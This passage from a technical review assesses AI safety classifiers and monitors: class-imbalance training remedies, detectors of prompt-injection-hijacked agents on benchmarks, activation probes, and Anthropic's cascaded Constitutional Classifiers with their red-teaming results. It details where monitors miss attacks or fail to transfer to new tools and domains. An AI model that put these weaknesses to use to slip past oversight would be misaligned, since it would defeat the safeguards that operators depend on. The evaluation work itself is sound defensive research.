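Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended these results to other models and real patients in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, in which 1.9% to 34.9% of cases were positive. Balancing the classes lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the mean squared error of the probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080. In one dataset, with 3.7 million blood glucose measurements, undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19. They tested only an even balance and suggest that a milder ratio, such as one positive to four negatives, might do less damage.

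It is less clear how well developers can correct the probabilities after resampling. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* (Piccininni et al., 2024) proposes a correction for models trained on randomly balanced data. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero et al., 2025) found that recalibration didn't always work. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports that the odds correction fails after SMOTE because the synthetic examples change what the positive class looks like. Fitting a new conversion from scores to probabilities on held-out data instead reduced the average calibration error from 6.1% to 2.1%.

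Liu's most extreme result came from a dataset with 34 positives. Undersampling left about 50 training examples, and the calibration error rose from 0.8% to 39.5%. Liu attributes this mainly to the lack of data, because another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the lack of data from the change in class shares. A classifier that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a 50% chance of being positive, for a calibration error of about 49%.

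### Weak and strong learners

*To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) compared three classifiers that were then state of the art with the weaker ones common in earlier studies. Balancing the data helped the weak classifiers but not the strong ones.

Intharah and colleagues found in their benchmark that the apparent value of SMOTE depends on the metric. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on the G-mean, 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on AUPRC. The G-mean combines recall with the share of negatives classified correctly, both at a single threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, a tuned threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the G-mean.

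Other results are more favourable to SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues discuss a 2019 benchmark by Kovács that covered 85 oversampling methods and 104 datasets. SMOTE raised average AUROC from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Moving the threshold can't change AUROC, so SMOTE must have improved the ranking. But the benchmark didn't include strong combinations of trees. Liu tested those on five datasets and found a smaller gain from SMOTE, from 0.850 to 0.867, while class weights reached 0.861 without synthetic data.

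Some published gains are errors caused by oversampling before setting aside test data, which puts copies or close variants of test examples in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications resample before splitting the data. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies on premature birth whose near-perfect results fell sharply once the reviewers split the data first.

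### Class weights in deep networks

Most of these experiments used tables with few columns, whereas output classifiers are usually large neural networks that read text. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights strongly affect deep networks early in training, but that this effect fades as training continues. For most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, they couldn't distinguish the final network from one trained without weights.

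The likely reason is that a large network can learn to classify every training example correctly and with near certainty. Once the loss on an unsafe example is almost zero, multiplying it by 256 changes very little. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern on artificial data and a standard image dataset.

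Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of the class weights with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so limits how certain the network becomes. But the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and they knew of no obvious way to choose it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't restore the effect.

A developer who gives unsafe examples a weight of 1,000 because misses are 1,000 times as bad as false alarms may therefore get a network that behaves as if both errors were equally bad. Weights probably matter more when a developer adapts an existing LLM and stops after a few passes through the data. Setting the threshold after training avoids the problem, because the threshold's effect doesn't depend on how long training lasted.

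### The number of unsafe examples

None of these remedies adds real unsafe outputs, and the number of real unsafe outputs limits what a classifier can learn. In logistic regression, an example with probability p of being unsafe contributes information in proportion to p × (1 − p). When unsafe outputs are rare, this is almost equal to p, so the total information is roughly proportional to the number of unsafe examples. In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) proves that the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positives, not of the whole sample, so halving the error takes four times as many unsafe outputs, however many safe ones the developer has.

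A simple case shows how little extra safe outputs can add. Suppose a developer has U unsafe and S safe outputs and wants to know how much some feature, such as length, differs between the two classes on average. If the feature varies equally within each class, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 / U + 1 / S, so the effective number of examples is

U × S / (U + S)

One measure of the information in a training set is the number of unsafe outputs times the number of safe outputs, divided by the total. With 100 unsafe outputs, this is 50 if there are 100 safe outputs, 80 if there are 400, 99 if there are 10,000 and 99.99 if there are 999,900. By this measure, undersampling the 999,900 safe outputs until a fifth of the data is unsafe keeps about 80% of the information, and balancing the classes keeps about half.

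The formula treats all safe outputs as alike, but some are easily mistaken for unsafe ones. A set of 999,900 safe outputs may include a few hundred of these hard negatives, such as a toxicology lecture that looks like advice on poisoning, and a random sample of 400 would probably contain none. A classifier trained without such outputs may flag many of them.

### Six strategies on five safety classifiers

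In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared six training strategies on AI outputs. They collected 41,944 prompt-answer pairs from seven models that anyone can download, and an LLM labelled 1,535 of the answers as harmful. They trained on 29,710 pairs, about 3.6% of them harmful, used another 5,236 to choose strategies and thresholds, and tested on the remaining 6,998.

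The strategies were ordinary log loss, weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the unsafe share to 20%. With roughly 1,100 unsafe training pairs, oversampling therefore used each unsafe pair about 6.7 times on average, while undersampling discarded about 24,000 safe pairs.

Mishra and colleagues applied the strategies to five existing safety classifiers, which they fine-tuned on the new data. For each classifier, they chose the strategy with the highest recall on the validation set, using the F1 score to decide between strategies whose recall was within 0.02 of each other. They then set the threshold to the value that gave the highest F1 on the validation set and kept it for the test.

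| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC before fine-tuning | AUPRC after | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary log loss | 0.076 | 0.683 | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.357 | 0.646 | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.252 | 0.885 | 74.9% | 87.6% |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.615 | 0.685 | 57.6% | 75.9% |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.099 | 0.706 | 60.3% | 71.5% |

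No strategy was best for every classifier. Oversampling was best for two, and undersampling and weighted oversampling were best for none. Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well with so few unsafe examples, but they chose it for DeBERTa. They publish no scores for the strategies they rejected, so readers can't tell how much better the chosen ones were. Llama Guard's lead isn't evidence for weighted loss, because the five classifiers also differ in size and design.

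Chance may have strongly influenced the choice of strategy. The validation set probably contains about 190 unsafe pairs, so a recall of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, more than the 0.02 difference that counted as a tie. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 1,535 unsafe answers in the whole collection came from only 509 prompts. Recall is also a risky criterion for comparing these strategies, because a strategy that raises every score will increase recall at any fixed threshold, even if it ranks the pairs no better.

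Choosing the threshold by F1 also implies a ratio between the cost of missing an unsafe output and the cost of wrongly flagging a safe one. F1 is twice the number of unsafe outputs flagged, divided by the sum of all flags and all unsafe outputs. Flagging one more output that has probability p of being unsafe adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is greater than F1 / 2. Llama Guard's F1 on the test was 0.807, which corresponds to a threshold of about 40% on the true probability and a cost ratio of about 1.5. For LAYA, whose F1 was 0.654, the ratio is about 2.1. Few operators would say that letting through a harmful answer is only 1.5 or 2 times as bad as wrongly flagging a safe one.

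The threshold is also specific to the input it was chosen for. Given only the prompt, Llama Guard flagged almost every pair at the threshold chosen for complete answers. On complete answers, its test results imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%. At a base rate of 0.01% and the same recall, its precision would be about 0.8% instead of 75%.

### When changing the training helps

Training remedies can improve the ranking when the model is too simple to learn the true probabilities, as in the tests of weak learners and in the linear models of Dmochowski and colleagues. They may also make it easier to train a neural network, which learns from small batches of examples. If 3.6% of examples are unsafe, a random batch of 32 has a 31% chance of containing no unsafe ones. At 0.01%, the chance is 99.7%, and the network would go through hundreds of batches before one contained an unsafe output.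 Raising the share to 20% lowers the chance to less than 0.1%. This is a plausible reason to oversample for a large classifier, although Mishra and colleagues' published results don't show whether oversampling made a difference.

Undersampling also saves compute. A developer with 100 unsafe outputs and a million safe ones could train on all the unsafe outputs and 10,000 of the safe ones, using about a hundredth of the compute. It would be sensible to include hard negatives among the 10,000, although the developer would then have to recalibrate the classifier on ordinary outputs.

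A developer can test whether a remedy does more than move the threshold by training one classifier with it and one without, setting both to the same false positive rate on held-out data that has not been resampled, and comparing recall. If recall is the same, the classifier trained without the remedy is preferable because its probabilities need less correction. In that case, a developer with 1,000 unsafe examples would probably gain more from finding another 3,000 than from trying more ways to reweight the existing ones. By Wang's result, the additional examples would roughly halve the estimation error.

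## Benchmark tests of detectors at low false-alarm rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples that researchers use to compare detectors. Besides the high base rates already mentioned, a common weakness is training and testing on examples from the same source. Four studies from 2026 used harder conditions, including low base rates, unfamiliar tools and data, thresholds fixed before the test, and comparisons at equal false positive rates. In these studies, detectors with a high AUROC often gave poor alerts.

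Even these studies can't show how a detector would perform in deployment. Researchers choose the base rate in a benchmark or assume one in their calculations, so the results don't show how common unsafe outputs are in practice. None of the four studies measures what a miss or a false alarm costs an operator. The examples are recordings or answers to a fixed list of prompts, so they don't change in response to the detector. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one tested attackers who adapt.

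### Precision when attacks are rare

Abbasi and colleagues study agents hijacked by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads while working. The share of attacks or anomalies ranged from 16% to 86% across the evaluations they audited, but none varied the share within the evaluation. Only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC.

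To find out what such evaluations miss, they tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions involving email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, then calculated precision at several base rates. They also tested AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that uses an LLM to check whether each of the agent's actions pursues a goal the user did not set. It needs no training, and its built-in rule flags a session if the LLM finds any such action.

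| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features of behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| The same features and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| The same features and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| An LLM's judgement of each action (AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
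| All the words in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% |

The detector with tool counts has a precision of 80% on the test sessions, about half of which were attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 7.6%. An analyst who audits 1,000 sessions at that rate would get 203 alerts, about 15 of them real. At the 0.01% base rate used in earlier examples, about one alert in 2,500 would be real.

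The sequence detector catches fewer attacks but has three times the precision, because it flags less than a quarter as many safe sessions. Its recall is 68.2%, well below the 80% it achieved on the training data.

The word-based detector flagged none of the 825 safe test sessions, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of about 0.4%. Much of its near-perfect score also comes from how AgentDrift was made. Each type of session follows its own template, so the detector can recognise the template instead of the attack. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary safe training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

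### The mix of safe examples

Precision also depends on which safe examples the test contains. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, and the detector with tool counts flags 38.7% of them, compared with 11.8% of ordinary safe sessions. If h is the share of safe sessions that are hard negatives, then

false positive rate = h × 38.7% + (1 − h) × 11.8%

In the test set, h, the share of safe sessions that are hard negatives, is 27%. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 11.7% with no hard negatives, 7.6% with the test mix and 3.9% if every safe session is a hard negative. With no hard negatives, lowering the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would also reduce precision from 11.7% to 3.9%.

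Correcting precision for the base rate of unsafe outputs assumes that the mix of safe outputs stays the same. If a developer reports the false positive rate for each type of safe output, an operator can calculate the overall rate for a different mix. The operator still has to estimate that mix, which probably requires labelling a sample of safe traffic.

Hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, also matter when setting the threshold. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors that try to recognise harmful prompts before the model answers. Some were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). With thresholds set to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the monitors flagged 30% to 40% of harmless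 prompts that had been reworded to look suspicious.

Setting the threshold on one kind of hard negative did not keep false alarms low on another. When one probe's threshold was set to flag only about 4% of harmless prompts with violent-sounding words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination", the probe still flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. An operator therefore needs to set the threshold using safe examples of every kind that is common in its own traffic.

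Easy safe examples can hide other weaknesses. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) describes probes trained on English prompts and tested in other languages. The probes performed worse in languages with less training text when tested with hard negatives, but easy negatives hid this decline.

In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar report tests on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on pairs about the same topic. Some methods ranked requests well but blocked harmless ones at thresholds carried over from other data.

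### A test with four unsafe outputs

A benchmark with a realistic base rate can still be too small. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, gave harmful and harmless prompts to several small language models and trained a detector on the words in the answers. For Gemma, a Google model with relatively strong safety training, about 2% of the cases were successful jailbreaks. The detector had an AUROC of 0.670 and an average precision of 0.051, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking.

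These results rest on only four successful jailbreaks, so ranking just one of them first would give an average precision of at least 0.25. If the test had 4 unsafe and 196 safe cases, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.15 by a common approximation, so the detector may be no better than chance.

Luo and Gowda argue that stronger safety training makes the remaining unsafe outputs harder to detect. They compare Gemma with distilgpt2, a weaker model that produced 16 successful jailbreaks. The detector's average precision was 0.051 for Gemma and 0.180 for distilgpt2, where its AUROC was 0.702. But average precision rises with the base rate of unsafe outputs. If both tests had about 200 cases, 8% of those for distilgpt2 were unsafe, and the detector's average precision was between two and three times the chance level for both models. Most of the gap in average precision would then come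 from the difference in base rates rather than from worse ranking on Gemma.

The labels are another weakness, because they came from simple rules for identifying refusals and harmful instructions. The detector seems to have learned a style of writing. None of its 50 most heavily weighted words and phrases for successful jailbreaks referred explicitly to harm, and about a third were typical of instructions in general, such as "here are". In one false alarm, the model had refused to help with a threatening message and then listed sources of support.

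### Tools that the detector has not seen

An agent's tools change over time and differ between companies. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of a random share of tools from the detectors during the test. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that used a tool from the training data.

At full coverage, the sequence detector had the highest AUROC (0.936), followed by the detector with tool counts (0.879) and the behaviour-only detector (0.830). At zero coverage, the order was reversed. The behaviour-only detector still scored 0.830 because it never used tool names, while the detector with tool counts fell to 0.787 and the sequence detector to 0.674. The rankings changed near 50% coverage, so a company that chose the sequence detector for its higher AUROC could lose that advantage by replacing half its agent's tools.

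The thresholds also failed, with the sequence detector's false positive rate rising from 4.5% to 73.7%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be less than 3% even if it caught every attack, hardly better than the 2% expected from picking sessions at random.

The sequence detector handles unknown tools poorly because it represents them all with a single symbol that never appeared in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained another version with a random fifth of tool names replaced by the symbol. Its AUROC at zero coverage was 0.794, and its false positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage. With all tools known, it did about as well as the original.

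This remedy doesn't fix every threshold. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that converts the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the detector can process tool names it hasn't seen before. They left each of the five domains out of training in turn and tested the detector on it. The detector's ranking carried over to new domains much better than its threshold did. AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0% in the other two.

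Adjusting the threshold without labels helped only partly. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to set a threshold that produced the same share of alerts as before. This lowered the false positive rate of the detector with tool counts, but only to between 22% and 31% on average. At a 2% attack rate, the same method reduced the sequence detector's recall to between 12% and 27%.

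AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains have no tools in common. In a similar test on recordings of real agents, the behaviour detector and the detector with tool counts did not consistently switch ranks. The coverage at which they switch will therefore differ on other data, but a developer can measure it by hiding tool names in the same way.

### A second benchmark

Training on one benchmark and testing on another changes much more than the tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recordings of agents built on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test used 2,294 sessions in which an attack succeeded and 392 without an attack.

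None of the trained detectors distinguished the hijacked sessions from the safe ones better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of the safe sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The word-based detector, which had been almost perfect on AgentDrift, flagged no sessions.

Detectors of the same types trained on AgentDojo reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 on tasks they hadn't seen, so the new data were not too difficult to learn from. But even the best of these results may not mean much, because five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the safe ones. A detector can do very well by learning those phrases.

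Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, attacks and definitions of a hijacked session. Definitions alone can have a large effect. Adding 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to AgentDojo's safe sessions raised the AUROCs of the transferred detectors to between 0.57 and 0.65. Whether an alert about an unsuccessful attack is a false alarm depends on the operator's policy, since some operators would want to know about the attempt.

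AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It isn't trained on either benchmark, and it checks whether each action serves the user's request, which is closer to what defines a hijacking. But Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may be somewhat inflated.

The monitor's alerts would still be mostly false at a 2% attack rate:

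| Monitor | Benchmark | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Claude's precision of 32% on AgentDojo is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 20% to 59%, because its false positive rate there comes from only about 15 flagged sessions. On AgentDrift, where more than a quarter of the safe sessions are hard negatives, the same monitor did worse than the Llama version. An operator who had seen only the AgentDojo results would have expected about six times the precision that the Claude monitor achieved on AgentDrift.

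Jailbreak detectors also transfer unevenly between models. Luo and Gowda trained a detector on answers from one Qwen model. Its AUROC was 0.95 on a larger Qwen model and 0.52 on Gemma, but the Gemma figure is very uncertain because there were so few unsafe answers from that model.

### Thresholds fixed before the test

In deployment, an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the outputs it will apply to. Gao did the same with activation monitors, setting thresholds on one set of safe cases and testing them on others. The thresholds gave 95% confidence that the false positive rate would stay below a cap of 5% or 10%, if the new cases came from the same population.

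The monitors had a different target in each of the four tests. On Models Under Pressure, they had to recognise prompts about high-stakes situations. They had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request on LASR; whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions on AgentDojo; and whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task on ST-WebAgentBench. Recall here means the share of these target cases that a monitor flagged, and "safe" means all other cases.

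The table shows the monitor that combined activations with information visible in the text:

| Test | Safe cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Recall, 5% cap | False positive rate, 5% cap | Recall, 10% cap | False positive rate, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
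| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations were still useful in the first two tests. With the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, a monitor that used only the text had a recall of 37.8% on Models Under Pressure and 61.3% on LASR. But no monitor reached Gao's preset goal of 80% recall at both caps. That goal was a project rule and wasn't based on an estimate of costs, so an operator might accept lower recall or need higher recall.

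Gao separates three reasons why a monitor with a high AUROC can fail as an alarm.

ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. By the sample-size formula given earlier, that is too few to certify any cap on the false positive rate below about 12%. Gao's rule therefore set no threshold, and the monitor's false positive rate was zero only because it never flagged anything.

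Counting individual steps would have hidden this problem. The same benchmark's test set contained 2,237 recorded steps, but its safe runs came from only 28 task templates, and runs from the same template are too similar to count as independent.

A shortage of safe cases probably also lowered recall on Models Under Pressure. With 69 safe prompts and a 5% cap on false alarms, the threshold had to be the highest score any of them received. The monitor then flagged only 0.7% of safe prompts in the test, far below the cap. More safe prompts could have justified a lower threshold, which might have caught more.

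**Overlapping scores.** LASR had 372 safe cases, so lack of data was a much smaller problem. Gao checked this by removing the safety margin that the 95% guarantee requires. For the monitor that used only activations, recall at the 5% cap rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%. More calibration data can't help with most of the unsafe cases it missed, because too many safe cases scored higher.

At the 10% cap, removing the margin raised the same monitor's recall from 77.8% to 81.3%, but the monitor then flagged 11.4% of safe cases, exceeding the cap. When Gao trained the monitor specifically for false positive rates below 10%, recall at that cap rose to 81.1% with the guarantee in place, while AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. This fits the earlier point that AUROC mostly measures parts of the curve that operators don't use. The result was exploratory, though, and training for the 5% cap reduced recall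 from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The most striking overlap was on AgentDojo, where a monitor that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases with false alarms capped at 5%. This is partly because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts at a task but applied the cap to cases of up to ten attempts each. False alarms add up over repeated attempts, so the threshold has to be higher to stay within the cap.

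A text-only monitor showed a similar pattern on AgentDojo. With false alarms capped at 5%, it caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each case was a single attempt, and 2 of 38 when each was ten attempts. These samples are so small that even if a monitor caught none of 38 cases, its true recall could still be as high as 9%. Gao labels the test insufficient because it fell short of the 40 unsafe cases set in advance as the minimum.

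On AgentDojo, as mentioned earlier, certified thresholds exceeded their 10% false-alarm cap. There were enough safe cases to certify the thresholds, and the monitor in the table caught more than half of the unsafe cases. But it also flagged 15 of the 75 safe test cases (20%), and the monitor that used only activations flagged 14. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets came from the same benchmark but had different user tasks, which was apparently enough to make the guarantee fail.

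Operators can check for each of these problems separately. The sample-size formula shows whether they have enough safe cases. If recall remains low without the safety margin, they need a better detector. If the detector flags too many cases in a fresh sample of safe traffic, they need to set the threshold again on cases that resemble that traffic. Collecting more examples from the original benchmark would help only with a shortage of safe cases.

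### Compared with the model's own refusals

Models already refuse some harmful prompts, so Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar used a model's refusals as a baseline for monitors that detect such prompts. They counted refusing a harmful prompt as a catch and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused, and compared how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model caught.

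They tested 15 openly available models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that the surface of the text was a poor guide to harm. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. Monitors that had been almost perfect on ordinary prompts did not do much better:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the prompt | 22.5% |
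| Classifier based on word frequencies | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the prompt | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Linear classifier based on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 43.9% |

Latent Guard checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or the average for harmless ones. It caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused when it used activations from the end of the prompt, but more when it used activations from just before the reply. Those later activations also reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

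To separate these two signals, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π(A) be the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals on these prompts, and π(B) the same for B. Their measure is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If the scores reflect only the prompt, the same prompts score high on both models. Because B answers each prompt that A refuses, π(B) then equals 1 − π(A), and Π is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, Π is positive. Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 at the end of the prompt and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal had a Π of 0.49.

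The same pattern held for all 38 tested combinations of method, training data and reading position. Those with a Π of 0.25 or more caught more harmful prompts than the model refused, and those with a Π of 0.18 or less did not clearly do so. The activation monitors that outperformed the model's refusals therefore did so largely by reading its refusal decision in more detail, including cases where it nearly refused. Llama Guard 3 is more independent of the monitored model because it doesn't use that model's activations.

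A monitor is useful to an operator when it catches harmful prompts that the model would otherwise answer. Just before the model replied, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model then refused but only 18% of those it answered. Of 1,000 harmful prompts, the model would refuse about 320 by itself, and the monitor would catch about 120 of the other 680.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the same tendency and attributes much of it to explicit wording, which both models and monitors treat as a sign of harm. It recommends that developers report recall on the requests a model would answer.

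Measuring that recall requires knowing which answers are harmful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. An LLM reviewed 135 such replies to harmful prompts and judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The monitor's 18% may therefore include many prompts that had received a harmless reply.

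## What deployed classifiers show

A company that deploys a classifier has plenty of real traffic but hardly any labels for it. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their deployed classifiers are therefore mostly flag rates, the share of all traffic that a classifier flags. A flag rate puts an upper limit on false alarms, because every false alarm is a flag, but it doesn't measure misses.

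### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", rules for what Claude may and may not help with, and uses it to generate synthetic training examples. In 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced a version with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

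In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a new system on production traffic, measured over a month of shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but production traffic also includes real attacks. If 0.01% of queries were unsafe and the classifier caught all of them, a fifth of the refusals would be correct.

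Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for most of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Nearly all of these conversations are presumably harmless, so this essentially caps the false positive rate, and it doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a miss does. But the false positive rate can still differ between groups of users. One of the new classifiers flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did, although all of them refused 0.1% of WildChat.

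### Why a cheap screen can raise many false alarms

The new system is a cascade with two stages. The first is a screen that takes little compute and checks every exchange. It escalates suspicious exchanges to the main classifier, which takes more compute, and the system can refuse only after this second check. The screen is a linear probe, which reads the activations that Claude already produces while writing its answer. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Per million exchanges, the system would run about 55,000 extra checks and refuse about 500 times, compared with about 55,000 refusals if it refused everything the probe flagged.

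Suppose the screen has recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁, and the main classifier refuses a share r₂ of the unsafe exchanges it receives and a share f₂ of the safe ones. For the whole system,

recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The main classifier receives only the exchanges that the screen flags, so it can correct the screen's false alarms but not its misses. If the screen has a recall of 85%, the system's recall can't exceed 85%. The screen therefore needs a low threshold.

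A false alarm by the screen costs much less than a wrongful refusal, because it only sends the exchange to the main classifier. In Anthropic's system, fewer than 1% of escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. If a wrongful refusal costs one unit and a run of the main classifier costs a thousandth of a unit, a false alarm by the screen costs about 0.01 units on average. The operator can then accept about a hundred times as many false alarms as wrongful refusals for the same total cost.

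In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the main classifier's threshold to limit refusals on WildChat and the screen's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. The screen was a small LLM that used about a third as much compute as the main classifier. It escalated about 10% of traffic to the main classifier, so each exchange used on average 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute of a main-classifier run, and the screen accounted for 77% of that. Replacing the screen with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalating 5.5% of traffic reduced the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction they report.

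A probe that checks an answer while Claude is writing it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on the average of its log odds over 16 consecutive tokens (short pieces of text), so that one odd word would not be enough to trigger it. For escalated exchanges, the system combines both classifiers:

final log odds = 0.55 × probe's log odds + 0.45 × main classifier's log odds

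The probe still contributes at this stage because it makes different errors from the main classifier. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the two together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

### Refusal rates and red-teaming results

Going from 0.38% to 0.05% looks like an 87% reduction in refusals, but the two figures come from different traffic and different implementations. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic:

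| System | Share of traffic refused | Compute compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small LLM as the screen | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe as the screen | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

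The final system refuses about a third less than the rebuilt version. It refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, and its clearest advantage is that it needs very little compute.

Anthropic found the vulnerabilities by paying red-teamers to attack the system. A vulnerability counted as serious if one strategy got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, but no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

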